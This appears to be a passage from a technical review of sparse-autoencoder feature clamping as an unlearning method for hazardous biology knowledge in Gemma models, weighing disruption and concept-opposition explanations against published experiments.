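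RMU can lower ‖z̄ − s u‖² by shifting all the activations together, but it can lower the other term only by making them all alike. Shkabrii and colleagues give the example of a model that should forget that someone's father was a florist and their mother a game developer. If RMU moves every activation to s u, the later layers receive the same vector for both parents, and the model has to answer both questions the same way.

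Clamping does not have this effect. Suppose feature i is active on all N tokens, with activation f_j on token j and mean f̄. After the clamp, the deviation of token j from the mean is

(z_j − z̄) − (f_j − f̄) v_i

The clamp value c cancels out. Clamping removes only the differences between tokens that come from the feature's own contribution, and zeroing would remove those too. The later layers still receive different vectors for the florist and the game developer. The assumption behind the theory of RMU therefore doesn't hold for clamping, so the theory's conclusion about random logits doesn't automatically apply.

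A stray trigger word can evidently disturb an unrelated answer even when activations are shifted without collapsing. Dang and colleagues also trained a variant of RMU that shifts activations by using the original activation plus a random vector of fixed length as its target. When "SARS-CoV-2" appeared in an MMLU question, this variant lost 20.8% of its accuracy, about as much as ordinary RMU, which collapses activations.

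### When a shift amounts to a collapse

A long enough shift has almost the same effect as a collapse, because transformers normalise the residual stream before each layer. Gemma 2 divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries. Apart from some learned weights, each layer's input therefore depends on the vector's direction but not its length.

Most of the information about concepts also appears to lie in an activation's direction. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) trained simple classifiers to detect truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity from the activations of seven models. The classifiers did about as well on activations rescaled to length 1 as on the raw activations. Classifiers given only the length did little better than chance.

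Suppose an activation has length H, and a clamp adds an edit of length m at right angles to it. The result has length √(H² + m²), so normalisation shrinks the original content by a factor of

1 / √(1 + (m/H)²)

The edit also makes activations from different prompts more similar. If two activations of length H have cosine 0.5, adding the same edit of length m, orthogonal to both, raises their cosine to (0.5 + (m/H)²) / (1 + (m/H)²).

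| m/H | Original content after normalisation | Injected vector after normalisation | Cosine between the two prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

At m/H = 0.2, the later layers receive the original activation with a small vector added. At m/H = 3, they receive mostly the injected vector, and two quite different prompts produce almost the same activation, much as they do after RMU. Even then, about a third of the original signal remains, and a later layer could in principle still use it.

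An activation's length has some effect on stability. Aparin and Gaintseva rotated activations until they had a cosine of 0.7 with a chosen direction, then varied their length. Lengthening them by 20%, the most they tried, gave the best predictions on ordinary text in every run at that angle. Adding a vector at right angles to an activation also lengthens it, so a clamp may do less damage than a pure rotation by the same angle.

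### Where real clamps fall on this scale

When n features with nearly perpendicular decoder vectors are active together, m is about √n times c. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) confirm this for three features of gemma-2-2b-it in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*. The three unit decoder vectors add up to a vector of length 1.724, close to √3 (1.732).

The normal length of the residual stream is less certain. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen report a mean of 772 at layer 20 of gemma-2-2b-it, but clamping studies on this architecture mostly use layers 3 and 7, where activations are probably much shorter. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) reports mean lengths of about 940 at layer 0, 3,300 at layer 12 and 19,400 at layer 31 in a Gemma model with 46 layers. If length grows in similar proportion in the smaller model, its activations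 at layer 7, about a quarter of the way through, would be roughly 130 long. This rough estimate relies on a different model, so the table below uses both 772 and 130.

Using a single length for each layer is a fair approximation. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) examined the last token of 5,918 question-and-answer pairs in Gemma-2-2B and found that the standard deviation of the length was about 5–13% of the mean in each layer. Lengths can vary more between token positions. In the Qwen model that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen studied, the mean length was 1,577 for prompt tokens and about 840 for generated tokens.

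| Clamp | Edit length m | m/H and content left if H = 772 | m/H and content left if H = 130 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farrell and colleagues, 10 features at −10 | 32 | 0.04, leaving 1.00 | 0.24, leaving 0.97 |
| Farrell and colleagues, 10 features at −100 | 316 | 0.41, leaving 0.93 | 2.4, leaving 0.38 |
| Khoriaty and colleagues, Refusal Clamp at −500 | 500 | 0.65, leaving 0.84 | 3.8, leaving 0.25 |
| Khoriaty and colleagues, 5 features at −300 | 671 | 0.87, leaving 0.75 | 5.2, leaving 0.19 |
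| Muhamed and colleagues, 20 features at −500 | 2,236 | 2.9, leaving 0.33 | 17, leaving 0.06 |

These edit lengths leave out the small contribution of f_i and assume that all the selected features are active on the token. Token-by-token clamps usually edit fewer features, so their true edit lengths are lower. The number of features is exact for Muhamed and colleagues, whose text-level clamp edits all of them. The edit at their strongest setting is much larger than the original activation whichever length is right, and the disruption account is most plausible for this clamp.

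However, much of the suppression in their experiments already appeared at a clamp value of −25. If those runs also used 20 features, the edit had length 112 and left 0.99 or 0.76 of the original content. In that case, suppression began well before the injected vector dominated the activation.

### Evidence on whether direction matters

If disruption is the whole explanation, a random vector of the same length, added at the same tokens, should suppress as much knowledge as the real decoder vector. The decoder swap on gemma-2b-it and the success of Refusal Clamp both fit this prediction. So does a result in *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), where RMU still made Zephyr-7B and Mistral-7B fail WMDP questions when its target was a direction associated with truthfulness instead of a random one. Both models also scored higher on a test of truthful answers, so the choice of direction did have another effect.

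The best evidence for disruption comes from *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* by Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026). They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B on synthetic medical notes that contained names, patient IDs, phone numbers and email addresses. They then used negative scaling, which changes a feature's activation from f_i to −f_i, to try to stop the models from reproducing these details. They tested every combination of three models, three layers and four types of detail, for a total of 36 cases. As a control, they moved the same tokens by the same distance in random directions.

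In 17 of the 36 cases, the real feature lowered the log-probability of the private details enough to look successful. Only one case also had a drop in the details' rank among the model's possible tokens, with effects on both measures at least five times those of the random directions. Three cases qualified when the threshold was lowered to twice the effect.

At layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, random directions suppressed all four types of detail more than the chosen feature did. For email addresses, the feature had 9% of the random directions' effect. These edits also seem to have damaged the models more generally. In two of the cases that failed the test, the models lost 12 to 34 points on medical and general knowledge benchmarks, while the one successful edit changed scores by at most a point.

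The clearest counterexample is the successful case, at layer 16 of the Llama model, where the feature chosen for names had about 2,000 times the effect of a random direction. None of 20 other decoder vectors from the same SAE had nearly as large an effect. The specific direction can therefore matter a great deal, at least for reproducing memorised names. In 19 of the 35 failures, the feature did not lower the log-probability by the required amount, so those cases are not evidence of disruption. Lee and colleagues also used small SAEs and tested memorised strings, which a model may store differently from knowledge of a subject.

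Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that general damage depends strongly on the direction in which the activation is pushed. They pushed gemma-2-2b-it at layer 20 along three features at once and asked it for a soup recipe, an explanation of a car engine and instructions for changing a tyre. When they raised each feature by 200, which gave a combined vector of length about 345, 58.3% of the answers broke down, compared with 1.7% for random vectors of the same length. In a Qwen model, they used negative values. Three features together produced text full of meaningless codes in 7 of 72 answers, while random vectors with a similar effect on the activation's length and angle did so in 6 of 2,400. The random vectors still reduced the variety of the vocabulary by about a third.

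A long push can even lower a model's loss on a task. *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) steered Gemma 2 2B along features related to simple tasks, at scales from 30 to 300, and chose for each feature the scale that lowered the loss on a task the most. Several clamps in the table have lengths in or near that range. Length alone therefore doesn't determine whether an edit disrupts the model.

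Part of the conflict may come from different definitions of a random direction. Most directions in a space of thousands of dimensions probably have little effect on later layers, while decoder vectors are more likely to affect them. At layer 8 of Lee and colleagues' Llama model, the feature chosen for names had far more effect than arbitrary random directions, but 14 of 20 randomly chosen decoder vectors suppressed names more than it did. This is compatible with a weaker form of the disruption account, in which the clamped direction must be one the model uses but need not be related to the unwanted subject. Farrell and colleagues' random vectors were decoder vectors from the same SAE, so their experiment tested this weaker account, which held on gemma-2b-it but not on gemma-2-2b-it.

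### Evidence on confidence

If clamping disrupted the network, it should also make the model less sure of its answers. The clearest counterexample is question 841, where the clamped model confidently switched to a wrong option.

The normalisation effect alone can't explain such a switch. Suppose the right answer leads by 8 logits before the edit, and that this lead shrinks in proportion to the original content. The lead is then 5.7 logits at m/H = 1 and 2.5 at m/H = 3, which still gives the right answer a probability of 0.93 against a single rival. The lead gets smaller but never becomes negative. For a wrong answer to win, either the injected vector must raise that answer's logit relative to the right answer's, or the weaker signal must disrupt a later step, such as an attention head that no longer attends to the relevant word.

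Changing the order of the answer options gives some evidence of which kind of failure occurred. Farrell and colleagues report that clamping feature 9163 made the model fail question 841 in 19 of the 24 orders. A model that always chose the letter C would fail in 18, and one that always chose the same wrong statement would fail in all 24. The result of 19 fits neither pattern exactly and is also close to what guessing would give. For other features and questions, the number of failures ranged from 2 to 24, so one mechanism may not explain them all.

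Farrell and colleagues distinguish a model that has lost the information and guesses from one that has replaced it with different information and consistently gives the same wrong answer. If clamping disrupts the network, the model should guess, or consistently prefer one letter if the injected vector favours it. An experimenter could test this by recording which statement the clamped model chooses in each order of the options, and with what probability. If it confidently chose the same wrong statement in most orders, that would be strong evidence against disruption, because the model would still have to read the options to find that statement.

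### Evidence on whether the text degrades

A disrupted network should produce gibberish, as the RMU model does on hazardous prompts, and very large pushes along SAE features produce similar nonsense. *Steering Denoiser*, a 2026 student project, pushed gemma-2-2b-it at layer 12 by as much as the length of its median activation there (m/H of about 1). Perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is to a model, rose to 25 times its normal value. A language model graded the output's coherence at 21.8 out of 100, compared with 56.9 for a push half as long. The project tested one character trait on ten questions, so these figures are only a rough guide.

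A smaller negative push can change what a model writes while leaving the text fluent, at least for one feature. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen studied a feature in gemma-2-2b-it that responds to statements in which an AI system denies having feelings or opinions. Pushing the model by 200 in the negative direction, about a quarter of the mean activation length, made it write as "we" in every answer, while the variety of its vocabulary stayed at 98% of normal. At −400, about half the mean activation length, variety fell to 36%.

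The usual measures of side effects can't show whether clamping stays within such a range, because they mostly cover text that the clamp doesn't affect. The WMDP-Bio score can't show it either, because a model that could write only gibberish about viruses might get the same score as one that wrote fluent falsehoods about them.

A better test would have the clamped model write freely about biology and compare the result with text written under random decoder vectors of the same length. It would need more than a check for repeated words, because standard checks for loops and very short answers detected no breakdown in some of Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's outputs, even though vocabulary variety had fallen to about a third of normal.

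## The explanation that clamping opposes a particular concept

On gemma-2-2b-it, random decoder vectors suppressed fewer biology answers than the real ones, which disruption alone doesn't easily explain. The rival account is that later layers use the component of the residual stream along the decoder vector v_i to measure how strongly the text concerns a specific concept, such as natural selection. A negative clamp makes this component unusually low, so the later layers would process the text as if the concept were absent or even reversed.

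### Three versions of the account

"Absent" and "reversed" are different claims, and they predict different results as the clamp gets stronger.

In the cancellation version, a negative value cancels the signal that ablation leaves along v_i. Once the signal is gone, lowering the value more has no further effect.

In the reversed-support version of this explanation, the feature normally raises the logits of certain answers. If its effect on the logits is roughly linear, clamping it to a negative value pushes those logits below where they would be without the feature, and more negative values push them lower.

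In the opposite-concept version, −v_i lies close to the direction of some other concept. Clamping the feature to a negative enough value introduces that concept into text that doesn't mention it.

All three could happen in one network, because later components can respond to v_i in different ways. Suppose the leftover along v_i is 5.8, as in the earlier example. The table shows how three imaginary components would respond: a neuron that responds only to positive amounts, a linear path to the logits, and a neuron that becomes active when the amount along v_i falls below −8.

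| Feature value | Amount along v_i | Neuron for positive amounts | Linear path | Neuron for amounts below −8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (no edit) | 15.8 | 15.8 | 15.8 | 0 |
| 0 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 0 |
| −5.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −20 | −14.2 | 0 | −14.2 | 6.2 |

Zero ablation weakens the first neuron and the linear path but doesn't turn either off. Clamping the feature to −5.8 cancels both completely. By −20, the linear path has reversed and the other neuron has become active.

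Farrell and colleagues tested whether the direction matters at all by swapping the decoder vectors for random ones. This test can't distinguish between the three versions of the explanation, because the real vector should work better than a random one under all of them. On gemma-2b-it, random vectors worked just as well, so none of the three versions is needed to explain the suppression in that model.

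### Which wrong answer the model gives

Question 841, where clamping changed the answer from A to C, provides a little evidence on reversed support. Farrell and colleagues report that the logit for C rose as the logit for A fell. Losing support for A would lower A's logit but would not by itself raise C's. Something in the later layers must also have raised C's logit, such as an attention head that compares the options and shifts to the next best one when A weakens.

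C is also an odd choice if the clamp reverses the concept. Option A relies on selective pressure, the subject of feature 9163. In option D, the bats' living conditions have no influence on resistance, so a model that treated selection as absent should switch to D rather than C, which is about infections in captive bats. One question isn't enough to settle this, though, and C may already have been the model's second choice before clamping.

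Accuracy over many questions is another way to test this explanation. If the clamped features support the right option more than the wrong ones, reversing that support should push accuracy below the 25% expected from guessing. The best settings of Muhamed and colleagues brought accuracy close to guessing but not below it. Biology features may support all four options equally, so that reversing them disadvantages none in particular, but then reversed support doesn't explain why the model chooses the right answer less often.

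### The formal argument in Dynamic SAE Guardrails

Muhamed and colleagues support their method with four theorems, of which only Theorem 2 concerns what a feature does to the model's output.

Theorem 1 is about the SAE's decoder. Suppose the true activation differs from the reconstruction by Gaussian noise with variance q² in each of its d dimensions. The gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to v_i is then f_i times the noise, divided by q². Its average squared length is

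tr I_i = (d / q²) E[f_i²]

where I_i is the Fisher information, a measure of how precisely the data determine v_i, and tr is the sum of its diagonal entries. The more strongly a feature fires on average, the more precisely the data determine its decoder vector. This has no direct bearing on the language model's answers.

Theorem 2 turns to the answers and gives the influence formula described earlier. Its proof compares the outputs for any two values a and a′ of the feature:

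KL = (a − a′)² ‖u_i‖² / 2s²

u_i is again the change in the output per unit of activation, and s² is the noise variance. With a = f_i and a′ = 0, the average is proportional to E[f_i²]. This factor also appears in Theorem 1 and is the only connection between the two results.

The theorem doesn't cover a clamp at −20, but extending its linear assumption that far gives the clamp nine times the influence of ablation when f_i = 10. Even if the assumption held, this wouldn't support the idea that clamping opposes a concept, because a KL divergence has no sign. Raising the feature from 10 to 40 changes it by 30, as does lowering it to −20, so the predicted influence is the same. The formula therefore doesn't distinguish amplifying natural selection from opposing it, or determine whether the right answer becomes more or less likely.

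A smaller problem is that the factor ‖u_i‖² differs between features. It cancels when Muhamed and colleagues divide a feature's influence on the forget set by its influence on the retain set. But they then rank the features that pass this test by E[f_i²] on the forget set alone, where the factor doesn't cancel, so the top 20 may not be the 20 with the most influence on the output.

The remaining theorems concern the trigger. Theorem 3 is about a threshold on the share of a text's tokens on which a selected feature is active. If a higher share never makes a text less likely to belong to the forget set, this threshold catches the most forget-set texts for a given false-alarm rate. By Theorem 4, if the threshold spares some retain-set texts and no forget-set texts, the text-level clamp edits fewer retain-set texts than the token-level clamp and just as many forget-set texts. Neither result depends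 on the value that the clamp writes.

Muhamed and colleagues also describe their clamp as "selectively severing the causal pathway". In the causal notation they use, do(f_i = −c) means fixing the feature at −c whatever the text contains. This removes the feature's dependence on the text, but so does fixing it at 0 (zero ablation). The phrase is an interpretation that applies equally to both edits, so it can't explain why a negative value works better. Both edits also leave intact every path to the answer that bypasses the feature.

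After the token-level clamp, the feature's value still depends on whether the encoder detects the subject. It is −c at tokens where the encoder detects biology and 0 elsewhere, whereas zero ablation makes it 0 at every token.

### Whether a feature has the same effect in every context

Theorem 2 assumes that a feature changes the output in the same direction, u_i, whatever the text. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) tested how often this holds for zero ablation, using Gemma-2-2B and three SAEs of about 65,000 features each, trained on the residual stream after layer 12.

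For each feature, they took up to 64 contexts in which it was active. In each context they ran the rest of the model on the SAE's reconstruction, ran it again on the reconstruction without the feature, and recorded the change in the logits, Δ. Both runs leave out the reconstruction error, so the difference comes from the feature alone. The edit always points along −v_i, but attention and the later layers can turn it into different logit changes. The average cosine between pairs of contexts measures how well the changes agree:

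C = 1/(n(n − 1)) Σ_{j≠k} cos(Δ_j, Δ_k)

Here n is the number of contexts. If C is close to 1, removing the feature raises and lowers the same tokens every time. Where C was low, Hoang and colleagues looked for weaker patterns, such as changes that span only a few dimensions.

The comparison used two groups of features. The factual group came from a search for features that could change which country the model assigns to a city without changing the city's other attributes. The table covers the features from this search that had at least eight usable contexts.

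| SAE type | Factual features | One shared direction | Low-dimensional pattern | Diffuse or no clear pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 7,715 | 5 | 1,078 | 6,620 |
| TopK | 1,167 | 14 | 424 | 718 |
| Matryoshka BatchTopK | 1,750 | 6 | 530 | 1,211 |

Only 25 of these 10,632 features, about 0.2%, had one shared direction. Another 14 pushed the logits along a single line but in opposite directions in different contexts. Reversing one of these 14 would support a given answer in some texts and oppose it in others.

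For the other group, Hoang and colleagues chose features that were active on nearly all examples of tasks such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt, applying an invented rule or translating a word. They made 239 selections across the tasks and SAEs. Three had one shared direction, three had a low-dimensional pattern, and the other 233 were diffuse or had no clear pattern. They point out that this is expected for copying, since a feature that helps to copy "apple" has to raise different logits when the word is "car".

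The right answer to a multiple-choice question in WMDP-Bio is A in some orders of the options and C in others, so no biology feature can support it by always promoting the same letter. A later layer has to connect the text of an option to its letter. The simplest form of reversed support, in which a feature promotes a fixed set of tokens and the clamp demotes them, therefore can't explain the benchmark results.

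The explanation could still hold in a more flexible form, in which later layers always treat v_i as evidence of natural selection but use that evidence differently in each question. The logits would then vary even though the concept's meaning stayed the same. Hoang and colleagues measured effects only at the output and edited one token position per context, while clamping edits many words of a question. They also set features to zero and never to a negative value, so a strong clamp might produce more or less consistent effects than the ones they found.

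### Zeroing several features together

In the same study, Hoang and colleagues ran an experiment that bears on cancellation. At the last token of the prompt, they simultaneously zeroed all the features they had selected for a task, this time keeping the reconstruction error. They tested only examples that the unedited model got right. As a control, they zeroed the same number of other features with similar activity.

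| Task and SAE | Features set to zero | Accuracy left | Accuracy left in the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning labels, TopK | 9 | 18.4% | 93.6% |
| Assigning labels, ReLU | 25 | 76.5% | 93.4% |
| Invented rules, Matryoshka BatchTopK | 20 | 17.9% | 92.1% |
| Copying, ReLU | 5 | 95.7% | 98.3% |

In two of these cases, zeroing a group of features disabled the task almost completely. This fits the cancellation version, in which negative values would be unnecessary if all the related features were zeroed.

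The ReLU results are much weaker, so the choice of SAE matters a lot. The tasks also depend on information in the prompt, whereas WMDP-Bio tests knowledge learned in training. The results suggest that zeroing 20 biology features could make the model fail biology questions, but they don't show that it would.

### Negative amounts of a feature

An SAE cannot represent a negative amount of a feature, even when such an amount matters. In *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) showed this for steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. They used a Gemma Scope SAE with 16,384 features on layer 14 of the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. Their main example was a vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction. To build it, they subtracted the average activation on answers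 that reject correction from the average on answers that accept it.

Of the features active on either kind of answer, 51.2% were more active on the rejecting ones. The subtraction should give the vector negative amounts of these features, but the SAE assigns them all zero. Mayne and colleagues then looked at seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal. Of the 100 features that differed most between the two kinds of answer, 44 to 58 had negative amounts, depending on the behaviour. They conclude that steering vectors work partly by adding negative amounts of some features.

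This is weaker support for negative clamping than it may seem. Adding a vector that contains −8 of a feature lowers an activation of 10 to 2, which is still positive. Mayne and colleagues inferred the negative amounts from differences between answers and did not test whether pushing a feature below zero does anything that removing it would not.

They also found that, on random text, the model's activations had a large negative component along the direction of feature 4888. The SAE's encoder adds an offset of 86.20, which brings the feature's typical value to about zero. For a feature like this, zero activation means that later layers receive a component of about −86, as they normally do when the concept is absent. If the encoder and decoder directions are similar, an activation of 10 corresponds to a component of about −76. Ablating the feature returns the component to about −86, and clamping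 the feature at −20 lowers it to about −106.

A negative component along v_i is therefore not by itself a sign that a concept is reversed. It should be compared with the usual level on text about other subjects, and any test of cancellation should bring the component to that level instead of to zero.

### Concepts in opposite directions

Mayne and colleagues also found a pair of features that shows how the opposite-concept version could work. Feature 14004 was strongly active on answers that reject correction and inactive on answers that accept it. Its direction has a cosine similarity of −0.82 with that of feature 3517, which was rarely active on either kind of answer. The corrigibility vector has a strongly negative component along feature 14004's direction. When they passed the vector through the SAE, feature 14004 had zero activation and feature 3517 had a spurious positive activation.

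A clamp on feature 14004 would have a similar side effect. At an activation of 10, the feature contributes 10 × (−0.82) = −8.2 along the direction of feature 3517. At zero it contributes nothing, and at −20 it contributes 16.4. The SAE that Mayne and colleagues used treats a feature as active once it passes a threshold of 1.12 to 9.86, depending on the feature. If feature 3517's encoder measures only the component along its decoder vector and nothing else interferes, feature 3517 would switch on at a clamp between −1.4 and −12.

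An effect of this kind would be absent when the feature is clamped to zero and appear suddenly at a moderately negative value, as the change of answer on question 841 did. The resemblance is only suggestive, because the thresholds are part of the SAE and the model's later layers may have none. A cosine of −0.82 is also extreme, and Farrell and colleagues identify no such opposite for feature 9163.

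Mayne and colleagues raise the possibility that the same vector has different effects in different contexts. When feature 14004 is active, a small push against it reduces a concept that is present, but when the feature is inactive, the push adds something in the opposite direction. Mayne and colleagues leave open whether the model behaves differently in the two cases. The distinction would matter for the text-level clamp of Muhamed and colleagues, which also edits tokens on which the selected features are inactive. The clamp has nothing to remove on those tokens, so the whole edit points in the opposite direction.

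The opposite-concept version would be easy to test. An experimenter could pass the clamped activation back through the SAE's encoder, list the features that activate, and add them to an unclamped run to see whether they suppress the biology answers on their own.

### What positive steering shows about decoder vectors

All three versions require the decoder vector to represent the concept that the encoder detects. The best evidence for this comes from experiments that raise features instead of lowering them. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, labelled features with the tags that users gave their posts on Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites about biology, cooking, law and other subjects. A feature received a tag if the share of tokens on which it was active predicted the tag well.

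Jørgensen and Hansen then clamped each labelled feature to values between 100 and 575 in the chat version of Gemma-2-9B, at layer 17 or 32, while the model followed ordinary instructions. A language model rated the answers for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the labelled concept. At several sites the scores were close to those of LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, but lower than those from asking for the concept in the prompt.

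Jørgensen and Hansen also selected features using Arad and colleagues' output score, which estimates a feature's effect on the model's output, but leaving the score out made little difference. So features chosen only for when they activate also tended to produce the matching subject when raised. The values were as large as those of the strongest biology clamps, which suggests that a large edit can carry a specific meaning instead of merely disrupting the model. But the edits were in much deeper layers than those in most clamping experiments, and the same value is larger relative to the activation in the shallower layers. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" and consider it less useful in production.

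Labels from other sources can be much less reliable. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, raised single features in the same model to make it follow formatting rules. Raising three features with automatic labels related to JSON, a data format, produced correct JSON in 43.9%, 25.6% and 0% of cases. Two other features had labels that seemed unrelated to lowercase text, yet raising either one made the model write in lowercase in more than 90% of cases. Clamping a feature with a biology label may therefore oppose something other than biology.

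Raising features can also have no effect. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested whether steering could correct a model's medical errors. Qwen 2.5 7B, an open chat model, recognised 65 of the 144 urgent cases among 400 short patient descriptions and messages. A simple classifier could separate urgent from harmless cases almost perfectly using the model's activations. Basu and colleagues set the 20 features most associated with urgent cases to their average values on the cases the model had recognised, and then to twice those values. Neither setting changed which urgent cases the model recognised.

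The SAE is a likely reason the edit had no effect. Basu and colleagues trained it on only 62,662 token activations, and 1,455 features were active on an average token, so editing 20 of them may have changed very little. Raising random features had no effect either, which also suggests the edit was too weak.

The same study built a steering vector from the difference between recognised and missed cases and added it at several strengths. At strength 1 it corrected 5 missed cases and spoiled 5 recognised ones, while a random vector corrected 7. At strength 10 it corrected 19 and spoiled 4. The vector therefore corrected more cases than it spoiled only at high strength. Zero ablation could be weak for a similar reason, in that it edits in the right direction but by too little.

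None of these experiments used negative values. Raising a feature can make a model write about a subject even if lowering it below zero has no corresponding meaning. Jørgensen and Hansen call unlearning with SAEs the negative, or removal, side of steering, but this assumes a symmetry between raising and lowering a feature that their experiments don't test.

### Causes proposed in the clamping papers

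Few papers on clamping propose a cause. Farrell and colleagues suggest that the specific decoder vectors matter, but their decoder swap gave conflicting results, so this explanation lacks general support. Muhamed and colleagues propose the severed pathway as an explanation but do not test it experimentally. Khoriaty and colleagues report that their clamps work but do not explain why, and *SAEBench* uses the clamp only for measurement.

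Farrell and colleagues proposed two experiments. The first would compare the clamp with an ordinary steering vector built from biology-related prompts and prompts on other subjects. If both suppress the same answers, the SAE's particular decoder vectors are not essential. The second would trace how the clamp affects related features in later layers. They left the tracing to future work, and Muhamed and colleagues judged their clamps by benchmark scores, so neither study shows what happens in the model between the edit and the answer.

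For such a trace, an experimenter could run gemma-2-2b-it on one question with the biology feature unedited, set to zero, and clamped to several negative values, and use the Gemma Scope SAEs to record the active features in each later layer. If the clamp only cancels leftover signal, later biology features should weaken at zero and disappear at a moderately negative value, with no new features replacing them. If it introduces an opposite concept, a small and consistent set of new features should appear as the clamp gets stronger. If it causes disruption, many unrelated features should activate, much as they would if a random vector of the same length were added.

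Reversed support would be harder to detect, because the SAEs in later layers can't represent negative amounts either. They would show zero for a reversed biology feature, and perhaps a spurious positive amount of another feature, as happened with features 14004 and 3517. The experimenter would also need to record the component along each later feature's decoder vector and compare it with its usual level on unrelated text.

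## Whether the knowledge is gone or only kept out of the answer

Clamping leaves a model's weights unchanged, and the answers return as soon as someone switches it off. In one sense, then, it clearly doesn't remove knowledge, though papers often describe it that way. Farrell and colleagues acknowledge this but suggest that clamping may still be useful when people can reach a model only through an API, a company's online interface, because those users can't switch the clamp off. Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *CRISP*, object that clamping offers no such protection once a developer publishes the weights.

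When a clamped model picks the wrong option on a multiple-choice question, it is hard to tell whether it can still use the relevant knowledge. It may fail to recall the fact, recall it but fail to match it to the right option, or carry it through to the last layers without outputting it. According to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), current evaluations rely on indirect measures and don't verify that the internal representations are gone.

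Researchers also disagree about what a successfully unlearned model should answer. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes one proposal, that the model should answer as one retrained without the forget set would, for example by giving a specific wrong answer. By that standard, the confident switch from A to C on question 841 could count as a success only if a model that had never learned the material would make the same mistake.

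### Producing French and understanding it

*Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow*, an ICML 2026 paper, supports the view that SAE edits change only the output. The researchers suppressed language-specific features in Google's Gemma 3 and measured its ability to produce, comprehend and translate each language. Suppressing a single French feature suppressed French production but left French comprehension and MMLU performance intact. They conclude that SAE edits bias what a model says without changing what it knows, and ask whether the same is true of other edits to activations or neurons, and perhaps even of fine-tuning.

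The abstract describes the edit as "ablating (suppressing)" the feature, which could mean zeroing it or clamping it to a negative value. It also gives no figures for the loss of French. The result therefore can't help decide between zero and negative values.

A model that normally passes a comprehension test by a wide margin can lose some of its ability and still pass, so an easy test can't show that comprehension was intact. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), which argues that reading and writing share a single entangled code in language models, shows how hard it is to compare comprehension and production fairly. In one experiment, the researchers removed one attention head or sublayer at a time and compared the damage to each ability. They later withdrew two of the resulting statistics because one depended on the scale of the scores and the other was explained by a term common to both scores.

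Output language also seems unusually easy to switch. In *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering* (2025), changing one SAE feature at one layer of a Gemma model shifted the output language with up to 90% success. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) treats the choice of language as separate from the content. A model that can't write French can still express the same content in English, but suppressing a biology fact is supposed to affect the content itself.

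WMDP-Bio also tests comprehension more than writing. The model only has to recognise the right statement and give its letter, and clamped models still do this on most other subjects. A reluctance to write about biology wouldn't stop a model from answering "B", so the drop in accuracy suggests that the clamp interferes with reading the question, recalling the fact or comparing the options. The clamp probably affects more than the French edit did.

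The layer may explain part of the difference, because most biology clamps on Gemma 2 act early in the network. An edit in the last layer comes after any recall in earlier layers, so it can change only what the model writes. In the informal Harry Potter test from *Sparse autoencoder feature ablation for unlearning*, zeroing a feature in the last layer still made the model seem much less familiar with the books, though general damage may account for that result.

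No feature-level edit can reach knowledge in the reconstruction error. *Language Defaults Before Content* measures the limit this sets by an SAE's relative fidelity:

fidelity = 1 − ‖ĥ − h‖ / ‖h‖

where ĥ is the reconstruction of the activation h. If an SAE explains 65% of the variance, the missing part is about √0.35, or 0.59, times as long as the activation (treating the average activation as zero), which gives a fidelity of only 0.41. Whether the missing part contains usable biology is unknown.

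### What reordering the options can show

Farrell and colleagues suggest that testing all 24 orders of the answer options could help distinguish a model that is guessing from one that has replaced a correct belief with a wrong one, because the latter would choose the same wrong statement every time.

A model that guesses independently in each of the 24 orders gets 6 right on average, with a standard deviation of √(24 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 2.1, and gets between 2 and 10 right about 97% of the time. The clamped model got 5 right on question 841, which is typical of guessing. But several other ways of answering give the same or similar counts, so the count alone isn't enough to identify the cause.

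| What the clamped model does | Orders right out of 24 | Statements it chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses independently | About 6, usually 2 to 10 | Any of the four |
| Always picks the same letter | 6 | All four, six times each |
| Rejects the right statement and guesses among the others | 0 | The three wrong ones |
| Holds a swapped belief | 0 | One wrong statement |
| Always picks the longest option | 0 or 24 | The longest one |

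A consistent wrong answer doesn't prove that the clamp swapped one belief for another, because a model that always picks the longest option would also be consistent, even with no knowledge of biology. In question 841, the right answer, A, is the longest option and C is the second longest. If the clamp made A look wrong, a preference for long answers could explain the switch to C. But it wouldn't explain why the model still answered correctly in 5 orderings of the options, so more than one influence may be involved.

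With other features and questions, the model failed as few as 2 orders or all 24, and guessing is an unlikely explanation for either extreme. A guesser would fail all 24 orders on only about 1 question in 1,000 and would almost never fail just 2. Failing every order suggests that the clamped model avoids the right statement. When it fails only 2, the knowledge probably remains, but the model favors the right statement so slightly that some orders change its choice. These probabilities are rough, because a model's answers to near-identical prompts aren't independent.

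An experimenter could separate letter preferences from beliefs by sorting the 24 answers into a grid with a row for each statement and a column for each letter. Each statement appears under each letter in six of the 24 orders. A fixed letter preference would put every answer in one column, while a swapped belief would put every answer in one row. The experimenter could then prompt the clamped model, without any options, with the question of whether captive bats get more infections. If the answer is also yes, the case for a swapped belief is much stronger.

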